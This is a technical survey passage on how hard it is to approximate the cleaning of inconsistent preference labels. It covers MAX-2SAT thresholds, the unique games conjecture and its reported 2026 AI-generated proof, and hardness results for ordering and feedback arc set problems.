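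Lewin, Livnat and Zwick reached 0.940 in 2002 with a more flexible rounding rule that gives each variable its own threshold. Brakensiek, Huang and Zwick (2023), in *Tight approximability of MAX 2-SAT and relatives, under UGC*, describe the best choice of thresholds. Let b(a) = v(0)·v(a) be the bias of variable a, which is 1 if the relaxed solution makes a fully true, −1 if it makes a fully false, and 0 if it is undecided. The algorithm makes a true with probability

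(1 + β b(a)) / 2, where β ≈ 0.94016567

is the approximation ratio itself. Even a variable with bias 1 comes out false 3 percent of the time.

The variables can't be drawn independently, because the relaxed solution also contains information about which of them should differ. The algorithm picks one random direction and measures how far the part of each vector perpendicular to v(0) extends along it. It sets a variable to true if this measurement passes that variable's threshold. Variables whose perpendicular parts point in opposite directions therefore tend to get opposite values.

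Lewin, Livnat and Zwick estimated their ratio numerically but didn't prove it. Sjögren later proved that it is at least 0.94016, and Brakensiek and colleagues determined the exact worst case with computer calculations that track every rounding error. They also found that instances are easier to approximate if no two-literal clause contains a negated variable, with a best ratio of 0.954. The same ratio holds if all the variables in such clauses are negated, since we can swap true and false.

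Translating strict good-or-bad labels into clauses produces instances of this easier kind. If the best rating satisfies a quarter of the labels, the ratio of 0.954 raises the guarantee from 70 to 77 percent of the number of labels that the best rating satisfies. An algorithm designed for MAX DI-CUT still guarantees more.

For a long time, nobody knew whether the 0.940 ratio for general MAX-2SAT could be improved. In 1997, Håstad's *Some optimal inapproximability results* proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio above 21/22, or about 0.9545, unless P equals NP. If the best assignment satisfies 10,000 clauses, the known algorithm satisfies at least about 9,402 on average, and Håstad's result ruled out a guarantee of more than about 9,545. The 2026 proof of the unique games conjecture showed that the lower figure is the limit, so Lewin, Livnat and Zwick's algorithm is the best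 possible.

### When almost all the clauses can hold

People who collect preference labels expect most of them to be consistent, so the best assignment should break only a small share ε of the clauses. If ε is 1 percent, an algorithm with an approximation ratio of 0.940 is guaranteed to satisfy only 0.940 × 99 ≈ 93.1 percent of the clauses, so it may break nearly seven times as many as necessary.

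*Note on MAX 2SAT* (Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev, 2006) gives an algorithm that breaks at most C√ε of the clauses, for some fixed constant C, when the best possible assignment breaks a share ε. Zwick's earlier algorithm had a cube root in place of the square root. At an ε of 0.1 percent, the square root is about 3 percent and the cube root is 10 percent.

The square root comes from the geometry of the hyperplane. Suppose two variables should have opposite values, and their vectors are a small angle δ away from exactly opposite. The relaxed solution loses only about δ²/4 of the constraint's value, but a random hyperplane fails to separate the vectors with probability δ/π. At an angle of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, the relaxed loss is 1 percent and the chance of failure is 6.4 percent.

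To handle clauses with "or", Charikar and colleagues also use the biases. They draw a random vector g whose components are independent standard normal variables, and make a true if

g · v(a) ≥ −b(a)/√ε,

where they take ε from the relaxed solution. A variable with no bias is equally likely to be true or false. If ε is 1 percent, a variable with a bias of 0.3 is true 99.9 percent of the time, whereas if ε is 10 percent it is true only 83 percent of the time. The closer the clauses are to being consistent, the more a given bias counts.

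The proof gives no value for C, and for realistic values of ε, whether the guarantee is of any use depends on C. The table compares the guarantees for two possible values of C with the guarantee from the ratio of 0.940.

| ε | Guaranteed by the ratio 0.940 | Guaranteed if C = 1 | Guaranteed if C = 3 | Upper limit for any efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.9% | 96.8% | 90.5% | 98.6% |
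| 1% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 70.0% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 5.1% | 85.2% |

With C = 1, the square-root guarantee is better than the ratio only when ε is below about 0.4 percent. With C = 3, it is worse than setting the variables at random for two-literal clauses, even when ε is 1 percent.

The constant is known for MAX CUT. Khot (2014), in *Hardness of Approximation*, explains that if a share 1 − ε of the edges can be cut, Goemans and Williamson's algorithm cuts at least 1 − arccos(1 − 2ε)/π of all edges, or roughly 1 − (2/π)√ε. The guarantee is 93.6 percent when ε is 1 percent and 79.5 percent when ε is 10 percent. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more, and translating each edge into two clauses gives the upper limits in the last column of the table. At 10 percent, the ratio of 0.940 is already within one percentage point of the limit, so better algorithms could make a real difference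 only for cleaner data.

Strict good-or-bad labels are much easier to satisfy approximately when almost all of them can hold. Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev, in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Maximum Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, replace a constraint such as a ∧ ¬b with the two single-literal clauses a and ¬b. A broken label breaks one or two of these clauses. If every constraint is a strict label, we satisfy the most clauses by rating a response good if it wins more labels than it loses. This rule therefore breaks at most twice as many labels as the best good-or-bad rating. For example, if the best rating satisfies 99 percent of the labels, the rule satisfies at least 98 percent. In the earlier example with four responses and six labels, the rule gives the best rating, with A and C good and B and D bad.

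However, labels that are nearly consistent as a ranking can be far from satisfiable when the only ratings are good and bad. In the same example, the best ranking breaks only one label, but ε is one half with these two ratings, so a guarantee for small ε doesn't help.

### Minimizing the number of deletions

Cleaning means deleting labels, so a natural measure of an algorithm is how many more clauses it deletes than necessary. Suppose there are 10,000 clauses and deleting 10 of them would make the rest consistent. An algorithm guaranteed to keep only 94 percent of the maximum may delete about 600, sixty times as many as necessary. Minimizing the number of deletions is called Min 2CNF Deletion. It has the same optimal assignments as MAX-2SAT, but an approximation guarantee for one implies little about the other.

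The best known guarantee for Min 2CNF Deletion comes from an algorithm that Agarwal, Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev published in 2005. It deletes at most O(√log n) times the minimum number of clauses, where n is the number of variables. With natural logarithms, √log n is about 2.6 for a thousand variables and 3.7 for a million, but the actual bound multiplies these numbers by an unspecified constant.

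Arora and Makarychev, in *Approximating Min UnCut and Min-2CNF Deletion*, explain how the algorithm works on the implication graph. An assignment splits the literals into a true set and a false set, with a in one exactly when ¬a is in the other. Each broken clause corresponds to two arrows from the true set to the false set, so the task is to find such a split with as few of these arrows as possible.

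The algorithm first solves a vector relaxation that assigns each arrow a length equal to its contribution to the relaxed objective. It then uses a theorem by Arora, Rao and Vazirani to find two large mirrored sets of literals that are at least a distance of order 1/√log n apart. It enlarges each set by adding literals in order of their distance from it. A short arrow can cross the boundary only during a short part of this growth. So at some point the number of arrows crossing the boundary is at most the total length of all arrows divided by the distance available for growth, up to a constant, which gives the factor √log n. The algorithm fixes the truth values of the literals in the two enlarged sets and repeats the procedure on the remaining literals. Each round removes a constant share of the remaining length, so the bounds on crossing arrows for all rounds add up to at most a constant times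 the bound for the first.

If a fraction ε of the clauses must be deleted, this algorithm deletes at most a fraction O(ε√log n). Ignoring constants, this bound is better than O(√ε) when ε is below 1/log n, which is about 14 percent for a thousand variables and 7 percent for a million. In the example with 10,000 clauses and 10 necessary deletions, the algorithm would delete at most 26 clauses if there were a thousand variables and the constant were 1.

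No efficient algorithm can improve the √log n factor to a constant unless P equals NP. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that an OpenAI model produced, includes a proof of this for Min UnCut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as few edges as possible stay within a group. Min UnCut is a special case of Min 2CNF Deletion because each edge translates into a pair of clauses, and every uncut edge breaks exactly one of them. By contrast, for strict good-or-bad labels, counting wins and losses comes within a factor of two of the optimum.

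## The unique games conjecture and its proof in 2026

The 0.940 limit for MAX-2SAT follows from the unique games conjecture, a statement about another constraint problem. Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, other researchers spent two decades working out its consequences, and OpenAI published a proof in October 2026.

### What the conjecture states

A unique game has variables that each take one of k values, and constraints on pairs of variables. Each constraint matches the values one to one, so once we know the value of one variable, exactly one value of the other satisfies it. Take three variables with values 0, 1 and 2 and the constraints

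y = x + 1, z = y + 1, z = x + 1,

where counting wraps around from 2 to 0. If x is 0, the first constraint forces y to be 1 and the second forces z to be 2, but the third requires z to be 1. The other values of x fail in the same way, so the best assignment satisfies two of the three constraints.

When variables can take only two values, a constraint must require two variables to be either equal or different. A game in which every constraint requires them to be different is MAX CUT. A preference label is not a constraint of this kind, because knowing A's score still leaves many permitted scores for B.

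We can easily check whether all the constraints of a unique game can be satisfied at once. We try each of the k values for one variable and follow the constraints from there, since each one determines the next variable's value. This method fails if even 1 percent of the constraints must be violated, because a long chain will probably include a violated constraint, and every value after it will be wrong.

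The unique games conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that, for unique games with k values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than ε. If ε is 1 percent, an algorithm only has to distinguish games that are at least 99 percent satisfiable from games that are at most 1 percent satisfiable. In that case k must be at least 100, because a random assignment satisfies 1/k of the constraints on average.

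For looser constraints, where several values of one variable match the same value of the other, researchers had known since the 1990s that even games in which all the constraints can hold are NP-hard to distinguish from games in which at most a fraction ε can. For unique constraints, the best result before OpenAI's proof was that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which half the constraints can hold from games in which at most a fraction ε can. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) describe this result in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*.

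### From unique games to MAX CUT

In 2004, Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell showed how to turn a unique game into a MAX CUT instance.

They replace each variable of the game with a table of true-or-false variables, one for each string of k bits. In the table for value i, each entry is the i-th bit of its string. With three values, each table has eight entries, and the table for the second value is true at 010, 011, 110 and 111 and false elsewhere.

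A MAX CUT algorithm can put any values in the table, so the edges must be chosen so that tables that copy a single bit score higher. The test draws a random string s and makes a second string t by flipping each bit of s with probability 0.8445. The table passes if its entries at s and t differ. In the MAX CUT instance, each pair (s, t) is an edge whose weight is the probability of drawing that pair, so the table's probability of passing equals the share of the weight cut.

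A table that copies one bit passes exactly when that bit flips, which is 84.45 percent of the time. A table that records the majority of three bits passes 79.9 percent of the time, and the rate falls to 74.2 percent for the majority of a very large number of bits. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved that no table does noticeably better than 74.2 percent unless some bit has substantial influence, meaning that flipping it alone often changes the entry.

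The flip probability of 0.8445 is the one that makes the ratio of these two figures smallest. Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, write the two quantities as functions of a correlation ρ:

single bit: (1 − ρ)/2, many-bit majority: arccos(ρ)/π.

Their ratio reaches its minimum of 0.87856 at ρ ≈ −0.689. This is also the cosine of the worst angle for Goemans and Williamson's random hyperplanes, so the algorithm and the hardness proof have the same worst case.

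So far the test involves only one table. To bring in the constraints of the game, we pick a variable u at random, then pick v and w at random from the variables that share a constraint with u. The constraint between u and v matches their values one to one, so we can reorder the bits of v's strings to follow u's order, and do the same for w. We then run the test with one entry from v's table and the other from w's. The reordering requires a one-to-one matching, which is why the method needs unique games.

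Suppose some assignment satisfies 99 percent of the constraints. If we fill in each table with the bit for its variable's value, both constraints in a test hold at least 98 percent of the time, so the cut contains at least 0.98 × 84.45 ≈ 82.8 percent of the weight.

Conversely, suppose some cut contains noticeably more than 74.2 percent of the weight. Then many tables have influential bits, and these bits match across many constraints. Only a limited number of bits per table can be influential in the proof's sense, so we can give each variable a random value from a short list. This assignment satisfies a share of the constraints that depends on how far the cut exceeds 74.2 percent but not on k. If ε is smaller than that share and no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ε of the constraints, no such cut exists.

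An algorithm with a ratio above 0.742/0.8445, or about 0.879, could therefore tell the two kinds of games apart when ε is small enough. If the conjecture is true, that task is NP-hard.

### The bounds for MAX-2SAT

The same construction covers MAX-2SAT if we translate each edge into two clauses as before. The flip probability that gives the strongest hardness bound is now about 0.869. At that probability, tables that copy a single bit satisfy (1 + 0.869)/2 ≈ 93.4 percent of the clauses, and tables without an influential bit satisfy at most about 88.2 percent. The ratio is 0.9439, which is the bound that Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell obtained.

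In these instances, each variable appears as often with a negation as without. Lewin, Livnat and Zwick's algorithm had a ratio of 0.940, slightly below the hardness bound. In 2007, Per Austrin narrowed this gap by lowering the hardness bound to between 0.9401 and 0.9402, using strings in which one truth value is more common than the other. In the hard instances he found, about 68 percent of the literals have no negation and 32 percent do, or the reverse.

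Since Brakensiek, Huang and Zwick settled the algorithm's exact worst case, we know that it and the hardness bound meet at 0.94016567.

For nearly consistent instances, we set the flip probability close to 1. At 99 percent, a table that copies one bit fails 1 percent of the tests, while a table without an influential bit fails at least 6.4 percent. Each failed test breaks one of two clauses, so the first table breaks 0.5 percent of the clauses and the second at least 3.2 percent. As the first percentage shrinks, the second shrinks only in proportion to its square root. The conjecture therefore implies that Charikar and colleagues' guarantee of breaking at most C√ε of the clauses is the best possible, apart from the constant C.

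### Raghavendra's theorem

In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra extended the method to every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible when the permitted constraint types and the number of values per variable are fixed. If the conjecture holds and P differs from NP, the best approximation ratio for such a problem equals the integrality ratio of a standard semidefinite relaxation. The integrality ratio is the smallest value, over all instances, of the true maximum divided by the relaxed maximum.

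The proof takes any instance whose relaxed maximum exceeds its true maximum and turns it into a test for tables. A relaxed solution assigns each constraint a probability distribution over the values of its variables, and the test draws its strings from these distributions, one position at a time. Tables that copy a single position pass at the rate of the relaxed maximum. A table without an influential position can't pass much more often than the true maximum, because it can be used to round the relaxed solution to a real assignment, and no real assignment exceeds the true maximum.

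This means that one small example can prove a limit for all efficient algorithms. In the previous example, which had three responses and exactly one in each pair was supposed to be good, the true maximum was 5 of the six clauses and the relaxed maximum was 5.25. By Raghavendra's theorem, no efficient algorithm for MAX-2SAT can guarantee a ratio above 5/5.25, or about 0.952. This limit is slightly stronger than Håstad's 21/22, and worse instances lower it to 0.940.

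Brakensiek and colleagues used the theorem in this way to answer an old question about MAX SAT, showing that a ratio of 7/8 (0.875) is impossible when clauses can have any length. They constructed instances with clauses of one, three, four and five literals whose true maximum is less than 0.8742 of the relaxed maximum. A ratio of 7/8 is possible when clauses have at most three literals, and many had hoped it was possible in general.

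They also point out two limitations of the theorem. It doesn't give the value of the best ratio, which is why MAX-2SAT needed so much separate work. And although it gives an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to that ratio, the algorithm tries every rounding rule in a large family and is far from practical.

### The proof of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. They included a proof of the unique games conjecture. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

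The proof is a reduction from 3SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a set of clauses with up to three literals can all hold. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, the reduction turns a 3SAT instance into a unique game in deterministic polynomial time. If the clauses can all hold, some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the game's constraints. Otherwise, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ of them. The game's variables take bit strings of a fixed length as values, and every constraint is a shift like y = x + 1 in the example above, except that it adds a fixed bit string instead of 1.

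In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) traces which parts of the argument are new. Like the earlier partial results, the proof starts from Håstad's theorem that it is hard to approximately solve systems of linear equations with three variables per equation. It also keeps their main analytic tool, a theorem of Khot, Minzer and Safra about spaces of linear functions.

The main new part is a way to encode values. Each value corresponds to many long bit strings, and a nonlinear decoder C recovers the value from the string. Shifting the string x by a value v shifts the decoded value by the same amount, so C(x + v) = C(x) + v. The test adds random noise to x, which rarely changes the decoded value, so an honest encoding passes almost every test. But any sufficiently rich family of linear functions of the string detects the noise at least one time in eight. The noise therefore removes nearly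 all of a dishonest encoding except a simple part, which the older theorem can handle. In 2018, Barak, Kothari and Steurer proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose but couldn't fit them into a complete proof. OpenAI's proof keeps the simpler test and changes the noise.

OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42 percent of the results in the release came with a complete Lean proof. Xie counts 475 files for unique games. They cover the full conjecture, with the number of values fixed before the input arrives and ε and δ chosen independently. They also prove Håstad's theorem, the Khot–Minzer–Safra theorem and the PCP theorem, the 1990s result behind most proofs that approximation is hard. The steps from unique games to 0.940 are in older papers by Khot and his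 coauthors, by Austrin, and by Raghavendra, which people wrote and others have checked.

Some of the thresholds also have proofs that don't use the conjecture. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a separate proof that approximating MAX CUT beyond Goemans and Williamson's ratio is NP-hard, even for simple graphs without weights. That proof starts from established results about looser constraint games. The collection also contains a similar direct proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 for vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest nodes that touch every edge. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Aaronson quotes, says that the release also has a direct proof for constraint problems in general, which would include MAX-2SAT. Xie found that the model had been working on that general question when it took up the conjecture as an intermediate goal.

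### Reading the proof

Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the conjecture for much of her career, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Claims about the new encoding are scattered through the text, and she had to ask another OpenAI model to assemble them. She still thinks a proof with a more natural encoding may exist.

Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, is more relaxed about this in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). Early versions of important human proofs were often hard to read too. Fortnow never fully worked through the original proof of the PCP theorem, and Irit Dinur later found a much simpler one. He hopes for simplified versions of OpenAI's results, but none seems to have appeared for unique games by early December 2026. The lack of a simpler proof matters more to people who want to prove further results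 than to those who only need the thresholds, since the certificate settles whether the conjecture is true.

Dor Minzer of MIT and two students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had meanwhile been close to a related result. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Minzer began receiving messages on September 11 about a rumored OpenAI proof, and the three rushed to publish what they had.

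Their theorem concerns 4-to-1 games, in which four values of one variable match each value of the other. For every ε > 0, if the number of values is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish 4-to-1 games in which all constraints can hold from games in which at most a fraction ε can. It follows that coloring a graph so that neighbors always differ is NP-hard with any fixed number of colors, even if three colors are enough for that graph. Unique games can't yield this result, because they are easy to solve when all constraints can hold. For the same reason, Minzer's theorem is not a weaker version of the unique games conjecture and doesn't imply the MAX-2SAT thresholds. OpenAI's release included the corresponding theorem for 2-to-1 games, which is stronger.

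### The bounds before and after

| Problem | NP-hardness before October 2026 | Bound under the conjecture | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX-2SAT, approximation ratio | no ratio above 21/22 ≈ 0.9545 | no ratio above 0.94017 | NP-hard to beat 0.94017, which the best algorithm reaches |
| MAX CUT, approximation ratio | no ratio above 16/17 ≈ 0.9412 | no ratio above 0.87857 | NP-hard to beat 0.87857, which the best algorithm reaches; also has a direct proof |
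| MAX-2SAT, best assignment breaks a small share ε | must break some constant multiple of ε | must break a share of order √ε | NP-hard to beat order √ε, which the best algorithm reaches |
| MAX CUT, best cut misses a small share ε | must miss some constant multiple of ε | must miss about (2/π)√ε | NP-hard to beat (2/π)√ε, which the best algorithm reaches |

The proof changed none of the numbers in the third column. It removed an assumption that many researchers had doubted.

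### What has not changed

All these results still assume that P differs from NP. If P equals NP, efficient algorithms can solve MAX-2SAT exactly and none of the thresholds apply. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that nothing in OpenAI's release brings that question closer to an answer.

The thresholds also still describe worst cases. Real comparison graphs might be easier because each response usually appears in only a few labels. Buhai and colleagues studied the effect of such a limit on MAX CUT. If no node has more than d edges, an efficient algorithm can improve on the ratio of 0.879 by an amount of order 1/(d log d). With d = 20 and a hidden constant of 1, the ratio would rise to about 0.895. For large d, no efficient algorithm can gain more than order (log d)²/d, if NP-hard problems are also hard for randomized algorithms. Researchers had expected a larger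 gain, of order 1/√d. Limiting the number of comparisons per response therefore helps little by itself, and any substantial improvement has to come from other features of the data.

The reductions produce enormous instances that no dataset of preference labels will resemble. Each variable of a unique game with k values becomes a table with 2^k entries, so a game with a thousand values needs about 10^301 entries per variable. According to Xie, the number of values OpenAI's proof needs grows like a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) as the permitted noise shrinks. The reduction's running time is bounded by a power of the input size, and the exponent grows in the same way.

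A 2010 algorithm gives a reason to expect large powers. Arora, Barak and Steurer showed how to solve unique games in time exponential only in N^c, where N is the size of the game and c approaches zero as ε does. If c were 0.1 and a reduction turned 3SAT instances with n variables into games of size n^5, combining the two would solve 3SAT in roughly 2^√n time, far faster than any known method. Researchers have long known that this is impossible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, because the hypothesis states that 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ > 0. Under the hypothesis, the size of the games must therefore grow as an ever higher power of n as ε shrinks. The games in OpenAI's reduction do grow this way, so the reduction is compatible with the 2010 algorithm.

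The exponential time hypothesis turned out to be false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3SAT in 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another, which an internal version of its Claude model discovered. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, and both have Lean proofs. An exponent that grows more slowly than n can still grow much faster than √n, so a small reduction to unique games would be a great surprise, but no standard hypothesis rules it out any longer.

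NP-hardness results don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so every entry in the table still holds. The lower bounds that no longer hold are those on the time needed to find exact solutions. For example, the hypothesis implied that no algorithm could solve MAX-2SAT exactly in 2^o(n) steps, even when the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables n, and this is now known to be false. A circuit can count the satisfied clauses using a number of gates proportional to the number of clauses, and we can write each gate as a few 3SAT clauses. The new algorithms can then test whether some assignment satisfies at least a given number of the original clauses.

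Nobody can use OpenAI's algorithm to clean data. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try all the assignments. For the version that achieves the paper's main bound, the input must have at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

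## The worst case for ordering responses

A reward model can put the responses to a prompt in any order, so cleaning its training labels means finding a maximum acyclic subgraph of the comparison graph. An efficient algorithm can always keep half the labels. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fixed share, even when some ranking satisfies 99 percent of the labels.

### Keeping half the labels

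Each label holds in exactly one of any order of the responses and its reverse, so at least one of the two satisfies at least half the labels. In the earlier example with four responses and six labels, the order A, B, C, D satisfies four labels and its reverse satisfies the other two. A random order also satisfies half the labels on average.

Checking the reverse order would have prevented the greedy method's worst failure. With a hundred responses in the pattern that causes this failure, the greedy order satisfies only 99 of the 4,950 labels, and its reverse satisfies the other 4,851.

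No order can satisfy more than half the labels when, for example, every pair has two opposite labels. The interesting case is therefore a graph in which some order satisfies nearly all the labels and the algorithm has to find a good order.

### Nearly consistent labels

In 2008, Guruswami and colleagues proved that the unique games conjecture rules out any real improvement in this case. If the conjecture is true, then for every fixed γ > 0 it is NP-hard to distinguish comparison graphs in which some order satisfies at least a share 1 − γ of the labels from graphs in which no order satisfies more than 1/2 + γ. OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026, so the problem is now known to be NP-hard.

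Suppose γ is 1 percent. If an efficient algorithm kept more than 51 percent of the labels whenever 99 percent are consistent, we could use it to distinguish the two kinds of graph, and so solve every problem in NP. The same argument works if γ is one in a million. The problem becomes easy only when γ is zero, because the cycle test then ranks the responses directly.

The earlier bounds that didn't depend on the conjecture were much weaker. Newman showed that it is NP-hard to guarantee a ratio above 65/66, or about 0.985. *On the NP-Hardness of Approximating Ordering Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Austrin, Manokaran and Wenner, 2013) lowered this limit to 14/15, or about 0.933.

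Bhangale and Khot lowered the ratio again in 2019, to 2/3. *Approximation Algorithms and Hardness for Strong Unique Games* (2020) explains that they built on work on looser constraint games, which had already shown that half-satisfiable unique games are hard. They arranged for about half the variables to have all their constraints satisfied at once. In the resulting comparison graph, an order can satisfy nearly all the labels that come from those variables and half of the rest, or about three quarters in total. Since it is hard to find an order that satisfies noticeably more than half, the ratio is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3.

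### From ratings with few levels to full rankings

Raghavendra's theorem doesn't apply directly to rankings, because the number of positions grows with the number of responses. Guruswami and colleagues address this by comparing rankings with ratings on q levels, counting a tie as half a satisfied label.

They start from the acyclic graphs described earlier, in which a full ranking satisfies every label but a rating with few levels scores barely above one half. To see why such graphs exist, take two sets of responses, S and T. Count the labels in which a member of S beats a member of T, and subtract those in which a member of T beats a member of S. The graph's cut norm is the largest such difference over all choices of S and T, as a share of all labels. Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev proved that if some order of n responses satisfies a share 1/2 + δ of the labels, the cut norm is at least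 of order δ/log n. They also built an acyclic graph with m responses whose cut norm is only of order 1/log m.

Suppose a rating with q levels scores 1/2 + δ on that graph. If we merge all the responses on each level into one node, we get a graph with q nodes and an order that scores 1/2 + δ, so the merged graph's cut norm is at least of order δ/log q. Merging can't increase the cut norm, because every set of merged nodes corresponds to a set of original responses. Therefore δ is at most of order log q / log m, which we can make as small as we like by choosing a large enough m.

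The next step turns this graph into a test, much as in the proof for MAX CUT. Each variable of a unique game with k values becomes a table of responses, with one response for each string of k numbers between 1 and m. Sorting the table by the i-th number in each string represents assigning the variable its i-th value.

To produce a new label, the test draws a label "u over v" from the starting graph. For each of the k places, it shifts the correct ranking of the m responses cyclically by a random amount, then writes u's new position in one string and v's in another. It then replaces each number, with small probability 2ε, by a random one. The new label ranks u's string above v's.

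Sorting by one place satisfies almost all these labels. The resulting order can violate a label if the noise changed one of the two numbers, or if the shift moved v around to the front but not u. The proof makes the second failure rare by starting from many separate copies of the graph placed end to end, since a shift can split only one copy. With 500 copies and ε = 0.2 percent, the order satisfies at least 99 percent of the labels.

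Suppose no single place has much influence on an order of the table. We cut the order into q equal blocks and treat each block as a level, which gives a rating with q levels. This changes the score only for labels whose two strings fall in the same block. Membership in a block depends a little on many places, so the noise usually moves at least one of the strings out of the block. The chance that both strings land in a given block is at most about (1/q)^(1 + ε/2), so the chance that they share any of the q blocks is at most about q^(−ε/2). For large q, the order and the rating have about the same score. Raghavendra's argument converts this rating into a rating of the starting graph with about the same score. No rating of that graph scores much above one half, so the order can't score much above one half either.

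An order that scores noticeably higher must have influential places in many tables. As with MAX CUT, we can use these places to assign values to the game's variables. This step requires a version of the conjecture in which almost all the variables on one side of the game have *all* their constraints satisfied. Khot and Regev had already proved this version equivalent to the original.

With ε = 0.2 percent, q in this proof must be about 10^2000 for q^(−ε/2) to fall to 1 percent. If the hidden constants are 1, m must then be about 10^1,000,000 for log q / log m to fall to 0.2 percent, and each table has m^k responses.

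Guruswami and colleagues also proved a limit that doesn't depend on the conjecture or on P ≠ NP. For some comparison graphs, the best order satisfies barely more than half the labels, but a natural vector relaxation of the kind behind the 0.940 algorithm has a maximum close to 100 percent. Therefore, no method of rounding that relaxation can prove a ratio much better than one half.

### Judgments about three or more responses

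An annotation project could ask annotators to rank three responses instead of choosing between two. A random order matches a given ranking one time in six and puts the right response on top one time in three.

In 2011, Guruswami and colleagues, now including Håstad and Charikar, extended the theorem to every type of judgment about the order of a fixed number of responses. For each type, doing noticeably better than a random order is as hard as unique games, even if some order satisfies almost all the judgments. For example, if unique games is hard, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an order that puts the right response on top in noticeably more than a third of three-way rankings, even when some order reproduces 99 percent of them exactly.

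The problem remains if we split each three-way ranking into three pairwise labels. The theorem also covers partial credit, so it still applies when we score an order by the share of each ranking's pairs that it gets right. A random order scores one half on average, and one half is again the limit.

A few contradictions can matter a lot when judgments have the form "B is between A and C". A random order satisfies a third of such judgments on average. If some order satisfies all of them, an algorithm by Chor and Sudan finds an order that satisfies at least half. If even the best order violates a small fixed share of them, no efficient algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than a third.

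A similar limit applies to programs that read the data once and can't store much of it. *Streaming approximation resistance of every ordering CSP* (2021) proves that such a program can't beat a random order if its memory grows more slowly than the number of responses. This holds even for nearly consistent data and doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

### Deleting as few labels as possible

For minimum feedback arc set, the best known efficient algorithm deletes at most O(log n log log n) times the minimum number of labels, where n is the number of responses. Guruswami and colleagues trace this factor to a bound by Paul Seymour on the natural linear program for the problem.

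In the linear program, we can delete a fraction of a label. The program minimizes the total deletion, subject to the deleted fractions around every cycle adding up to at least 1. In the four-response example, every cycle uses the label B over C, so deleting that label completely and no others is optimal.

We turn the fractions into deletions by treating each fraction as the length of its label's arrow. Every cycle then has length at least 1. We pick a response s and a distance r below 1/2, collect all the responses we can reach from s within distance r by following the arrows, and delete the arrows that leave this set. Any remaining cycle lies entirely inside or outside the set, so we can repeat the procedure on each part.

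We could also collect the responses from which s is within distance r. The two sets have only s in common, since any other shared response would lie on a cycle of length less than 1. So one of the sets contains at most about half the responses, and we cut that one off. We can choose r so that the number of deleted arrows is within a factor of order log n of the total length of the nearby arrows. A response can end up in the smaller part only about log n times, so a simple analysis gives a factor of (log n)². Seymour's more careful choice of distances reduces this to log n log log n.

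The theorem on nearly consistent labels implies that no efficient algorithm can guarantee to delete at most a constant multiple of the minimum number of labels. If γ is 1 percent and there are 10,000 labels, it is hard to tell whether 100 deletions are enough or at least 4,900 are necessary. An algorithm that always deleted fewer than 49 times the minimum would distinguish these cases, because it would delete fewer than 4,900 labels only in the first. Smaller values of γ rule out larger constants in the same way.

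The *OpenAI Math Collection* contains another proof that doesn't use the unique games conjecture. It shows that guaranteeing any constant factor is NP-hard for directed feedback vertex set, the problem of deleting as few *nodes* as possible so that no cycle remains. For preference data, this means deleting responses along with all their labels. Guruswami and Lee, in *Inapproximability of Feedback Vertex Set for Bounded Length Cycles*, report that the best earlier NP-hardness factor was about 1.36, which came from vertex cover. If we replace each edge of an undirected graph with two opposite arrows, deleting a set of nodes breaks every cycle exactly when the set touches every edge.

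To carry the new result over to labels, we replace each response v with two responses, v₁ and v₂, and add the label v₁ over v₂. Each original label u over v becomes u₂ over v₁. Deleting the response v in the original graph corresponds to deleting the label v₁ over v₂ in the new one. We never need to delete u₂ over v₁, because every cycle through it also contains v₁ over v₂, the only arrow out of v₁. The minimum number of deletions is therefore the same in both graphs, and a constant-factor approximation algorithm for labels would give one for responses.

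A translation in the other direction turns algorithms for deleting responses into algorithms for deleting labels. Each label becomes a node in a new graph, with an arrow from the label "A over B" to the label "B over C". Deleting a node from the new graph corresponds to deleting a label from the original one.

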